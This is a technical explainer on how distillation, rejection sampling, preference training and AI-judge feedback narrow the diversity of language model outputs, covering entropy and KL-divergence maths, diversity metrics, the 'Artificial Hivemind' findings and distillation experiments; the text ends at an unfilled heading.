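# How distillation, rejection sampling and AI-judge feedback reduce the diversity of language model outputs

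## What output diversity is and where post-training can remove it

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers to the same prompt differ across many samples. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Post-training is all the training that follows, and much of it now relies on the output of other models: text that a stronger model wrote, samples that scored well on some test, and verdicts from a model acting as judge. The finished model tends to give better but less varied answers. A diversity loss is a drop in output diversity after a training step. Much of the literature uses "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse" for the same thing.

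### Answers as probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling program draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. For a fixed prompt, every possible answer y therefore has a probability p(y), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey). Sampling a few hundred replies shows the shape of this distribution, very little of which is visible in a single reply.

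Suppose a prompt has five equally good answers, and the model gives them with these probabilities before any post-training:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Each letter stands for a group of wordings with the same meaning, because a real model spreads its probability over too many strings to list. Later sections apply each training step to this distribution.

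The standard measure of its spread is the entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is the average surprise of a sample, where the surprise of an answer, −log p(y), is large if the answer is rare. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the five answers have an entropy of 1.454 nats. Few people have any feel for nats, so it helps to take the exponential:

effective number of answers = exp(H(p))

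The effective number of answers is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same spread. Here it is 4.28, which is below five because the model gives A more often than any other answer. If the model gave A 96% of the time and each of the other four 1%, all five answers would still be possible, but the effective number would be only 1.25.

### From base model to finished model

A base model is the model after pretraining. It continues whatever text it is given, including a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

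Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but changes the data to prompts paired with answers to imitate. Text from a teacher model usually enters post-training here. Training a student model to imitate that text, or the teacher's next-token probabilities, is called distillation. Rejection sampling also uses supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a test or a scoring model decides which to keep, and fine-tuning continues on those.

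Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. Human annotators marked the answers in early systems, but an AI judge can do it instead. In the older version of the method, developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores each answer. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the higher-scoring answer is to be marked as better. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A newer version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

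Reinforcement learning is also a method in its own right. The model writes attempts, each one gets a score, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the result, such as a maths answer or a piece of code, Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When a program can't check the result, an AI judge can supply the score.

One example is Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how its models are trained. The "Think" models are trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts. The "Instruct" models start from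 the fine-tuned Think model and are trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Their preference data include pairs that a GPT model judged. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The stage at which diversity is lost differs among these three routes, even though they start from the same base model.

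### Two measures of the gap between models

All of these methods move the model towards some target distribution, and the usual measure of how far it still has to go is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The measure has a direction. Write p for the target and q for the model in training:

forward KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

reverse KL = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it penalizes the model for giving too little probability to any of them. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs and penalizes those that are unlikely under the target.

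The five answers make the difference concrete. Let the target be the distribution in the table, and let a student drop E altogether and share out its 8% among the others in proportion. The reverse KL is only 0.083 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the target sometimes gives an answer to which the student assigns no probability at all. Now let another student keep all five answers in proportion but spend 8% of its samples on some nonsense answer F, which the target never gives. The two figures trade places: 0.083 nats forward, infinite in reverse. (A real model never assigns exactly zero, so in practice "infinite" means a penalty that grows without limit as the probability shrinks.)

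Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL to its training data. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that the fine-tuning loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. The objective therefore pushes the model to cover whatever variety the data contain but not to go beyond it, so fine-tuning on a narrow dataset trains the model towards a narrow range of outputs.

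### The target that a reward sets up

Reward training needs a little more algebra. Maximising reward alone gives no credit for variety: if five answers share the top score, a model that always gives the same one earns exactly as much as a model that gives all five. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to this objective itself. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The quantity to maximise becomes the average reward minus β times the reverse KL from the model to the reference. The distribution that maximises it is

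p∗(y) = p₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, r(y) is the reward of that answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and grows faster when β is small. The result is the reward-tilted distribution p∗. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the penalised objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β times the reverse KL from the model to p∗, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising this KL.

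DPO aims at the same p∗. Liu and colleagues go through the derivation, which solves the formula for r. The reward of an answer is then β log( p∗(y)/p₀(y) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can train the model directly on the pairs.

What p∗ does to diversity is easiest to see from the odds between two answers, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out:

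log( p∗(A)/p∗(E) ) = log( p₀(A)/p₀(E) ) + ( r(A) − r(E) )/β

If A and E earn the same reward, the last term is zero and A stays five times as likely as E, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards therefore don't make rare good answers more likely relative to common ones. If the rewards differ, the difference has a larger effect when β is smaller. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by 2.7. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used setting, the same gap multiplies them by more than 10^43.

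A KL penalty can keep every answer's probability above zero without preventing collapse, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will practically never be sampled. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that p∗ gives every answer a non-zero probability, provided the reference model does, but this doesn't support its conclusion that the KL penalty prevents collapse.

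Researchers disagree about how much reverse KL itself reduces diversity. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because reverse KL is "mode-seeking", meaning that it lets a model settle on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues in effect reply that this explanation is based on models too simple to match their target. They argue that a flexible model that reaches the optimum will reproduce the target under either forward or reverse KL, so the loss of diversity comes from targets that are already narrow. The two explanations are compatible because real training runs do not reach the optimum. But where the target is already narrow, changing the divergence alone will not restore the lost answers.

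Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early careful measurement in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs from versions of LLaMA 7B. On summarisation, the version trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences produced much less varied outputs than the supervised version on two of three metrics, while initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference. Raising the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, lowered diversity further. The formula for p∗ does not predict this, but it describes the exact optimum, and an actual training run may stop well short of that.

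### What a narrower model costs, and what it should lose

The harm from lost diversity is easiest to measure in repeated sampling. Many systems draw several answers and either keep the most common one (majority voting) or run a checker over all of them and need only one to pass. Researchers measure the second method with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With either method, sixteen near-copies are worth little more than one answer. Karouzos and colleagues compare two Olmo 3 variants that each solve about 49% of a set of algebra problems on a single attempt. Majority voting added 15 points for the variant with twice the diversity among its correct answers and 7 points for the other. The variants' training also differed in other ways, so this is only an association, though an expected one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite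 common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

In creative work, variety is part of what people want from the model. Karouzos and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that were less distinct from each other. On contested questions, a model that gives one considered view every time may be imposing it on people who have good reasons to disagree. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their metrics detect a narrower spread of answers but cannot identify which viewpoints have disappeared, and that a model could score as varied while leaving some out.

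Diversity loss also hinders later training, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at one prompt and scores each by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant. If all the attempts are the same, they get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

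Some of the loss is intended, however, because wrong answers also count as diversity. Suppose a base model gives the five good answers only half the time, in the proportions of the table, and spreads the other half evenly over ten wrong ones. Its effective number of answers is 13.1. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the good ones in proportion lowers that number to 4.28, which cuts the measured diversity by two thirds without losing any good answers. Kruszewski and colleagues explicitly target this distribution, filtering out incorrect answers and preserving the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Training that takes the effective number below 4.28 has started to remove good answers or to make some of them rarer relative to the others. Separating the two kinds of loss requires a way to check which answers are correct. Karouzos and colleagues could do this on only six of their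 fifteen tasks, and the proportions of the two kinds differed sharply among those six.

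## How diversity is measured and what the measures miss

The effective number of answers is simple to compute once the answers are sorted into labelled groups such as A to E. A real sample is unlabelled text, so someone has to decide which differences count. Researchers mostly leave this decision to automatic measures, and different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose two models each answer "Write a metaphor about time" sixteen times. The first always says that time is a river, but in sixteen wordings so different that no pair of neighbouring words appears twice. The second changes the idea but keeps the same sentence, filling the template "Time is a ..." with sixteen different nouns, such as river, thief and tailor.

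### Measures of wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. Distinct-n pools the n-grams from all the answers to a prompt and divides the number of different ones by the total, so a score of 1 means no n-gram repeats. On pairs of words, the river model scores 1 and the template model scores 0.38, because its 48 pairs include only 18 different ones. Counting ideas reverses the order, since the river model has one idea and the template model has sixteen.

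Longer answers tend to score lower on distinct-n because common words are bound to recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) tries to correct for this. It divides by the number of different n-grams to expect in random text of the same length:

EAD = U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C) )

Here U is the number of different n-grams in the answers, C is their total number, and V is the number of possible n-grams. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets V to the vocabulary size raised to the power n, which makes the correction very small for n-grams longer than one word. For 5,000 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of different words is about 4,760, a correction of 5%. For pairs of words, V is 2.5 billion and the expected number is practically 5,000, so EAD is almost equal to distinct-n.

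A distinct-n score also depends on whether n-grams are counted within each answer or across all of them. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) computes a version of distinct-n within each answer and then averages over answers. This detects repetition within an answer but not between answers, so sixteen identical one-sentence answers would get the maximum score if no n-gram recurs within the sentence.

### Measures of meaning

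An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To score a model, *Denoising Time Matters* embeds all the answers to a prompt, subtracts the cosine similarity of each pair from 1, and averages over pairs and then over prompts.

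Two sets of outputs can have the same mean pairwise similarity but contain different numbers of ideas. If sixteen outputs rephrase one idea and each has a similarity of 0.80 to the others, the mean is 0.80. The mean is also 0.80 for a set of five ideas made up of twelve river metaphors with a similarity of 0.88 to each other and four different metaphors with a similarity of 0.70 to everything else.

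The Vendi score starts from the same similarities but returns an effective number. Put the similarities of n answers into an n-by-n matrix, divide it by n, and find its eigenvalues λ. They add up to 1, so the entropy formula applies to them:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

It equals 1 for n identical answers and n for answers with no similarity at all. It can only be as good as the similarities, though. If sixteen answers express sixteen different ideas but the embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score is 3.9. (A floor of about 0.7 is realistic, as the re-examination below found.)

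Contradiction scores use a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A simple version gives each pair +1 for a contradiction, −1 for an implication and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. This can detect that "The tax should rise" and "The tax should not rise" are opposed, although they share nearly all their words. It helps little with metaphors, because calling time a river doesn't contradict calling it a thief.

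Sorting answers into groups by idea comes closest to measuring the effective number of answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier to decide whether each answer is functionally equivalent to an earlier one. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of answers, so it ignores how large each group is. Sixteen answers split 12, 1, 1, 1, 1 get the same score as sixteen split 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, although the effective numbers are 2.5 and 5.0.

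*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) measures diversity as the entropy over idea groups. This measure's correlation with other diversity metrics varied across three datasets, which the paper attributes to those metrics mainly measuring wording. That is plausible, but the correlations alone can't rule out noisy grouping, which could produce the same pattern.

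### Token entropy and the slope of pass@k

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in a sampled answer. Summing over positions instead, then averaging over answers, gives the entropy of whole strings, so the measure reflects variety in wording, not in meaning. Suppose every answer is 100 tokens long. A model that chooses evenly among sixteen ideas at one position, with every other token certain given that choice, has a token entropy of 0.028 nats. A model that always expresses the same idea but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every position has a token entropy of 0.69 nats, 25 times as high.

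Averages per token are also hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens differently. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) avoids this problem by using a separate model to measure how surprising each answer in a set is, per byte of text, given the answers before it.

The slope of pass@k needs only a record of which attempts were correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, then

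pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Two models can have the same pass@1 of 50% but gain different amounts from repeated sampling. If one always solves the same half of the problems, its pass@k stays at 50% however many attempts it gets. If the other has an even chance of solving each problem on every attempt, its pass@k reaches 99.998% at sixteen attempts. The second model's steeper curve shows that its later attempts solve problems the earlier ones missed.

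Improvement over repeated attempts may be luck, however. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a 25% chance of being right on the first attempt and a 99% chance of being right at least once in the same sixteen attempts. The slope also doesn't show whether sixteen proofs are different or copies of one, and it can't be steep for a model that is nearly always right on the first attempt.

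### Within a prompt, across prompts and between models

The result of any text-based measure depends on which texts are scored together. If a researcher pools the answers to 500 prompts instead of scoring each prompt separately, a model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt will look varied. Pooling can also make a model look repetitive when it gives varied answers to every prompt but begins them all in the same style.

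Variety between models is separate from variety within a single model. Two models that each repeat one answer have no variety individually, but a person who consults both may get two answers. If ten varied models draw from the same distribution, asking each of them once is equivalent to sampling one of them ten times. A developer who collects training text from several teacher models relies on variety between them.

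### Counting only acceptable answers

Because wrong answers and nonsense also raise most of these measures, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only acceptable answers. The simplest form of this quality-adjusted diversity is

number of different acceptable answers / number of answers sampled

One study measured diversity on 108 programming tasks made from competition problems. Each prompt described the input but not what the program should do with it, and each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was acceptable if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on all the tests. Both checks relied on running the programs, so the study didn't need human readers or an embedding model to make these judgments.

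Adjusting for quality reversed the ranking of models by diversity. On an embedding measure, base models were more diverse than versions trained with preference data or reinforcement learning, by 2.29 standard deviations. On quality-adjusted diversity, those versions were more diverse than the base models, by 1.29 standard deviations. The ranking also reversed on 100 creative writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity.

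Both rankings can be right. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which four run, and all four do different things. A trained model also writes 32, of which 24 run, but those 24 do only eight different things. Measured over all samples, the trained model is more diverse, scoring 8/32 against 4/32. Measured over working programs alone, it is less diverse, because two thirds of its programs are duplicates and none of the base model's are. Shypula and colleagues found that, among working programs, preference-trained models repeated themselves more than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The reversal therefore shows that a fixed number of samples can yield more distinct usable answers even as the usable answers become more repetitive. It is not evidence that preference training leaves good answers as varied as before.

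Their main comparisons use a pairwise version of the score. As printed, the formula for programs is flawed because it counts a working program and a broken one as different from each other. Even if all the working programs were identical, raising their number from 4 to 16 out of 32 would raise the score from 0.23 to 0.52. The formula for creative writing doesn't have this flaw, so the reversal doesn't depend on it, but the creative writing result relies on the judgement of one language model.

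*Denoising Time Matters* instead discards wrong answers before measuring diversity. It keeps only the problems on which every method got at least three of five answers right. This comes closer to measuring the loss of good answers, but it leaves out the harder problems.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" results

The best-known measurements of sameness in open-ended answers are in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real conversations with GPT-4 and chose 100 for testing, such as requests for a motto, a short story or a metaphor. More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and with sampling limited to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The researchers measured how similar two answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from OpenAI's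 text-embedding-3-small.

For 25 of the strongest or largest models, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Across the full list of models the figure was 70%, and for some of the smallest it was far lower, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct exceeding 0.8 on only 20% of prompts. Jiang and colleagues did not measure quality, so it is unclear how much of the small models' variety came from good answers.

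Answers from different models were nearly as similar, and the average for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from unrelated developers, reached 0.81. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. Rewording the prompt made little difference. In a test with 42 models, similarity was 0.821 among answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and answers to its paraphrases. In the paper's leading example, 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

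These results measure output diversity at one moment rather than a loss of diversity. Jiang and colleagues tested models after post-training and left the comparison with base models to future work, so their numbers can't show which training step, if any, made the answers so similar.

### The re-examination

A re-examination from September 2026 disputes how to read these numbers. It uses new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the original models.

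The two-cluster claim did not hold up. A language model read each of the 2,150 original time metaphors and recorded what it compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of them, thieves in 4.5%, and weaving, supposedly the second cluster, in 3.3%. There were 144 different comparisons, or 78 without one model that answered with long lists of ideas. One comparison dominated and the many others were rare. This is still little variety, and the critics don't claim otherwise. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried, which makes it a favorable example for the original argument.

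The critics' second objection concerns the baseline. Two answers to unrelated prompts share no topic, so almost any two answers to the same prompt will look similar by comparison. A stricter baseline is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The critics identified such pairs in two ways:

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
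| --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas, sorted by a language model (15 prompts) | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas, sorted by clustering of embeddings (50 prompts) | 0.723 | 32% |

So a similarity above 0.8 doesn't establish that two answers share an idea. Some of the effect remains, however. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of answer pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, roughly two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This comparison assumes that 61.2% is a share of individual pairs. Their main results count prompts by average similarity, and if the 61.2% does the same, the two shares aren't directly comparable.

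The high floor matters less when researchers measure diversity loss, because they compare answers to the same prompts before and after a training step, and both sets of answers share much of the floor. But a training step that makes all answers longer or more uniform in style could raise the floor, and the embedding measure would then record a loss even if the ideas had not changed.

The figure of eight models among the 50 most similar answers also lacks a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues compare it with one, the number expected if models never overlapped. If the models were completely interchangeable, the expected number would be about 22. Nobody has measured what the number would be for a group of independent writers.

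Jiang and colleagues also concluded that developers need to address the problem in training. The critics answer that changing the prompt can raise measured diversity. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised an embedding-based measure of variety within each model by 66%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that chance could easily explain. The most common idea became less common, but more answers could not be classified. It remains unclear whether better prompts produce more ideas, or answers of equal quality.

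The critics do not settle whether the hivemind effect is real, mainly because neither side has a matched set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a crowd of human writers might do so nearly as often as models do. The critics tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Human comparisons exist for narrower tasks. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to standard creativity tests much more similar to each other than people's answers were, even after controlling for differences in response structure.

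## How the distillation objective sets the student's diversity

Distillation requires choosing whose text to train on and which KL divergence to minimise. The teacher can write the answers in advance, or the student can write its own and have the teacher score them token by token. Papers often present the two choices as one, so when a student trained on its own text produces less varied output than its teacher, it is hard to tell which choice caused the loss. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) separates the two.

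### Whose text, and which divergence

Let p be the teacher and q the student, as before. The quantity to minimise is

loss = E[ Σₜ D( p(· | x, y<t), q(· | x, y<t) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer to it, y<t is the part of the answer before position t, and D is the chosen divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token distributions. The average runs over prompts and answers. Training is off-policy if the teacher generates the answers and on-policy if the student does. The advantage of on-policy training is that the student gets feedback on its own mistakes.

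In this formula, a developer can choose D independently of which model writes y. The two choices become linked when the derivation starts from a divergence between whole answers. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, so the reverse KL between whole answers breaks down into token-level reverse KLs on text that the student wrote. Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so its whole-answer version needs the teacher's text. A developer who starts from whole answers ends up with one of these two pairings and may never consider reverse KL on the teacher's text or forward KL on the student's.

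In practice, training usually does not optimize the whole-answer objective exactly. After the student writes an answer, the update treats the text as fixed and adjusts only the next-token distributions along it, so it does not account for how each token affects the rest of the answer.

Developers who have only the teacher's text can use it to estimate forward KL, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but reverse KL requires the teacher's probabilities.

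The choice of divergence D hardly matters if the student is close to the teacher on every token, because forward and reverse KL then have the same gradient to first order. It matters when the student starts far from the teacher or is too small to reproduce it.

### Forward KL makes the student wider than its teacher

At an optimum of forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove that

H(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

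where each term is an average over the positions in the training text. The student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the gap that training failed to close.

The proof is short. A language model computes a score for every token, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 sharpens the distribution, and a number slightly below 1 flattens it. At an optimum neither change can lower the loss, so the loss must be flat in that direction. The derivative is zero only if the average score is the same whether the tokens come from the student or from the teacher. A token's log-probability is its score minus a constant for that position, so the average of log q is also the same under both models:

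H(q) = −Σ q log q = −Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Because the result holds on average, the student can still be narrower than the teacher at some positions.

A small example shows where the extra width comes from. Suppose a student is too small to tell two prompts apart and must use one distribution for both. The forward KL is lowest when the student uses the ordinary average of the teacher's two distributions, while the reverse KL is lowest when it uses their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

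| | A | B | C | Effective number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, first prompt | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| Teacher, second prompt | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1.97 |

The forward-KL student's entropy is 1.040 nats, the sum of the teacher's entropy (0.742) and the remaining forward KL (0.298). The extra entropy comes from mistakes, such as giving B a quarter of the time on the first prompt, where the teacher almost never does. The reverse-KL student mostly gives C, which is safe on both prompts, and rarely gives A or B even where they are good answers.

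Because pretraining and fine-tuning also minimise forward KL, the equation predicts that a trained model's entropy will equal its loss on its training data. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and on eight smaller Pythia models. Entropy and loss matched closely, although the theory assumes training to an optimum and developers often stop earlier. After fine-tuning, they still matched on the fine-tuning data but not on the pretraining data.

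The theorem compares the student only with its teacher, so a student's output distribution can be wider than a narrow teacher's and still be much narrower than it was before training. The OLMo 2 models lost entropy during fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning uses forward KL, because the fine-tuning text had low entropy.

### Reverse KL usually narrows the student

No such equation exists for reverse KL, but splitting it into two terms shows what to expect:

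KL(q‖p) = −Σ q log p − H(q)

The first term is small when the student keeps to tokens that are likely under the teacher. The second term lowers the loss as the student's entropy rises. If the teacher's distribution is peaked, the first term usually outweighs the second, and the student's distribution narrows. If the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, log p is almost the same for every token, so the first term barely changes with the student's choices and the second term widens the student's distribution.

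This exception also occurs with the student that can't distinguish two prompts. Suppose the teacher follows the five-answer distribution from the first section on one prompt and reverses it on the other, so that E has 40% and A has 8%. The teacher's effective number of answers is 4.28 on each prompt. The forward-KL student's is 4.92 and the reverse-KL student's is 4.99, almost the maximum of five.

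Zucchet and Linderman found the same switch in a larger toy model, where a single-layer student had to learn a separate next-token distribution over 64 tokens for each of many contexts. Reverse KL left the student with less entropy than the teacher, but with more when there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher's distributions were too flat. In their experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's. In practice, then, reverse KL reduces diversity, though it may still raise entropy above the teacher's at individual token positions.

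Many systems use the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which blends forward and reverse KL using a weight λ that runs from 0 (forward KL) to 1 (reverse KL). Early in training, the toy student's entropy fell smoothly as λ rose, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at a certain value of λ. A weight that looks harmless in a short run might therefore produce a much less diverse model in a long one.

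To save memory, developers often compute the divergence over only the k most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. In the toy model, this changed the student's entropy, and the effect depended on whether the k tokens were chosen by the student's or the teacher's probabilities and on how the probability of the remaining tokens was handled.

### A test that crosses the two choices

To measure the effects separately, Zucchet and Linderman trained the same student, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, in all four combinations of text and divergence. They repeated each combination with three teachers, post-trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for twelve runs in total. In each run, they trained the student on maths problems for 800 steps, then measured the token entropy of its own answers to problems from MATH500, a benchmark of competition-style maths.

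The choice of divergence had a larger effect than the source of the training text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and on both kinds of text. Training on the student's own text gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller. On-policy distillation's reputation for reducing diversity therefore comes from the reverse KL that is usually used with it. Teacher size made little difference, perhaps because all three teachers were distilled from the same larger models. Zucchet and Linderman report that Zhao and colleagues also found that the source of the text mattered much less than the direction of the KL.

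However, each combination ran only once per teacher. The entropy figure also pools all tokens, so long answers count for more than short ones, and Zucchet and Linderman warn that averaging per answer can show the opposite trend. A second measurement partly addresses this problem by using a fixed set of answers from the teacher, whose lengths can't change. Forward KL again raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Neither measurement counts different ways of solving a problem, so the experiment shows which choice drives token entropy but not how many ideas the student loses.

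### Where reverse KL loses options, and two repairs

Reverse KL reduces diversity most where the teacher has several reasonable ways to continue. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how often such positions occur in answers to problems from AIME, an American maths competition. They counted a token as high-entropy if the next-token distribution had an entropy of at least 1.0, equivalent to about 2.7 equally likely options. These made up 18.5% of the tokens for the teacher, Qwen3-8B, and 6.8% for a 1.7B student after on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Each model wrote its own answers, so part of the difference may come from differences in the text. The comparison also lacks the student's figure from before training, so it doesn't show whether distillation reduced the student's diversity.

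Their remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL at the positions where the teacher is uncertain:

loss at position t = reverse KL + α · 1[ H(p) > τ ] · forward KL

The bracket equals 1 if the teacher's entropy is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues set α to 1 and τ to 0.8, so the extra term applies to roughly 15 to 20% of tokens. They compute this term over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so that the student doesn't have to learn the long tail of improbable ones.

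The repaired students kept more high-entropy tokens, and their scores improved more with several attempts per problem than with one. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, pass@8 rose by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points for students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while single-attempt accuracy rose by 1.2, 1.0 and 1.8 points. More varied correct attempts would produce this pattern, but the largest gain depends on few problems. Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, and seven more solved problems on those three account for about two thirds of the 4B student's average gain in pass@8.

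It is also unclear how much the threshold contributes to diversity. Jin and colleagues tried adding forward KL at every position instead, testing the 1.7B student on four benchmarks. Single-attempt accuracy was 0.8 to 2.5 points lower than with the threshold on all four. Pass@8 was the same on two, lower on one and higher on one. Restricting forward KL to uncertain positions may therefore mainly protect accuracy, with the diversity coming from forward KL itself.

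A different repair changes reverse KL from within. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, pick out the target token m, meaning the one that actually comes next in the training text, and split the divergence in two:

KL(q‖p) = KL( q̃ ‖ p̃ ) + (1 − q(m)) · KL( q̂ ‖ p̂ )

The first term compares only how the two models split probability between m and all other tokens combined. The second compares how they divide the remaining probability among those other tokens. The factor 1 − q(m) is a problem because it lets the student shrink the second term by raising q(m) instead of matching the teacher on the other tokens.

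In an example where the five answers are tokens and A is the target, the student already gives A the correct 40% but spreads the remaining 60% evenly over the other four. The first term and its gradient are both zero. The second term still has a gradient of −0.020 with respect to A's score, so the next training step pushes A's probability above 40%. The remedy replaces 1 − q(m) with a constant γ, which removes the push on A.

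This explains less than Luong and colleagues suggest. The same algebra applies to any token chosen as the target, including a rare one, so every token that already matches the teacher gets pushed up while some mismatch remains elsewhere. Tokens that are already likely get a larger push because the push is proportional to the token's probability.

In their tests, the remedy restored little of the variety in wording. Distinct-n on word pairs was 0.755 with forward KL, 0.600 with reverse KL and 0.622 with the remedy, which recovers about a seventh of the difference. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much answers overlap, was practically the same for forward and reverse KL. The remedy did improve quality, raising a 1.3B student's average overlap with reference answers from 21.1 to 23.1 on a scale of 100. The experiments used GPT-2 and OPT models, which are several years old, and only fixed text from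 the teacher, so they are weak evidence about the on-policy setting in which developers now mostly use reverse KL.

### The case for reverse KL

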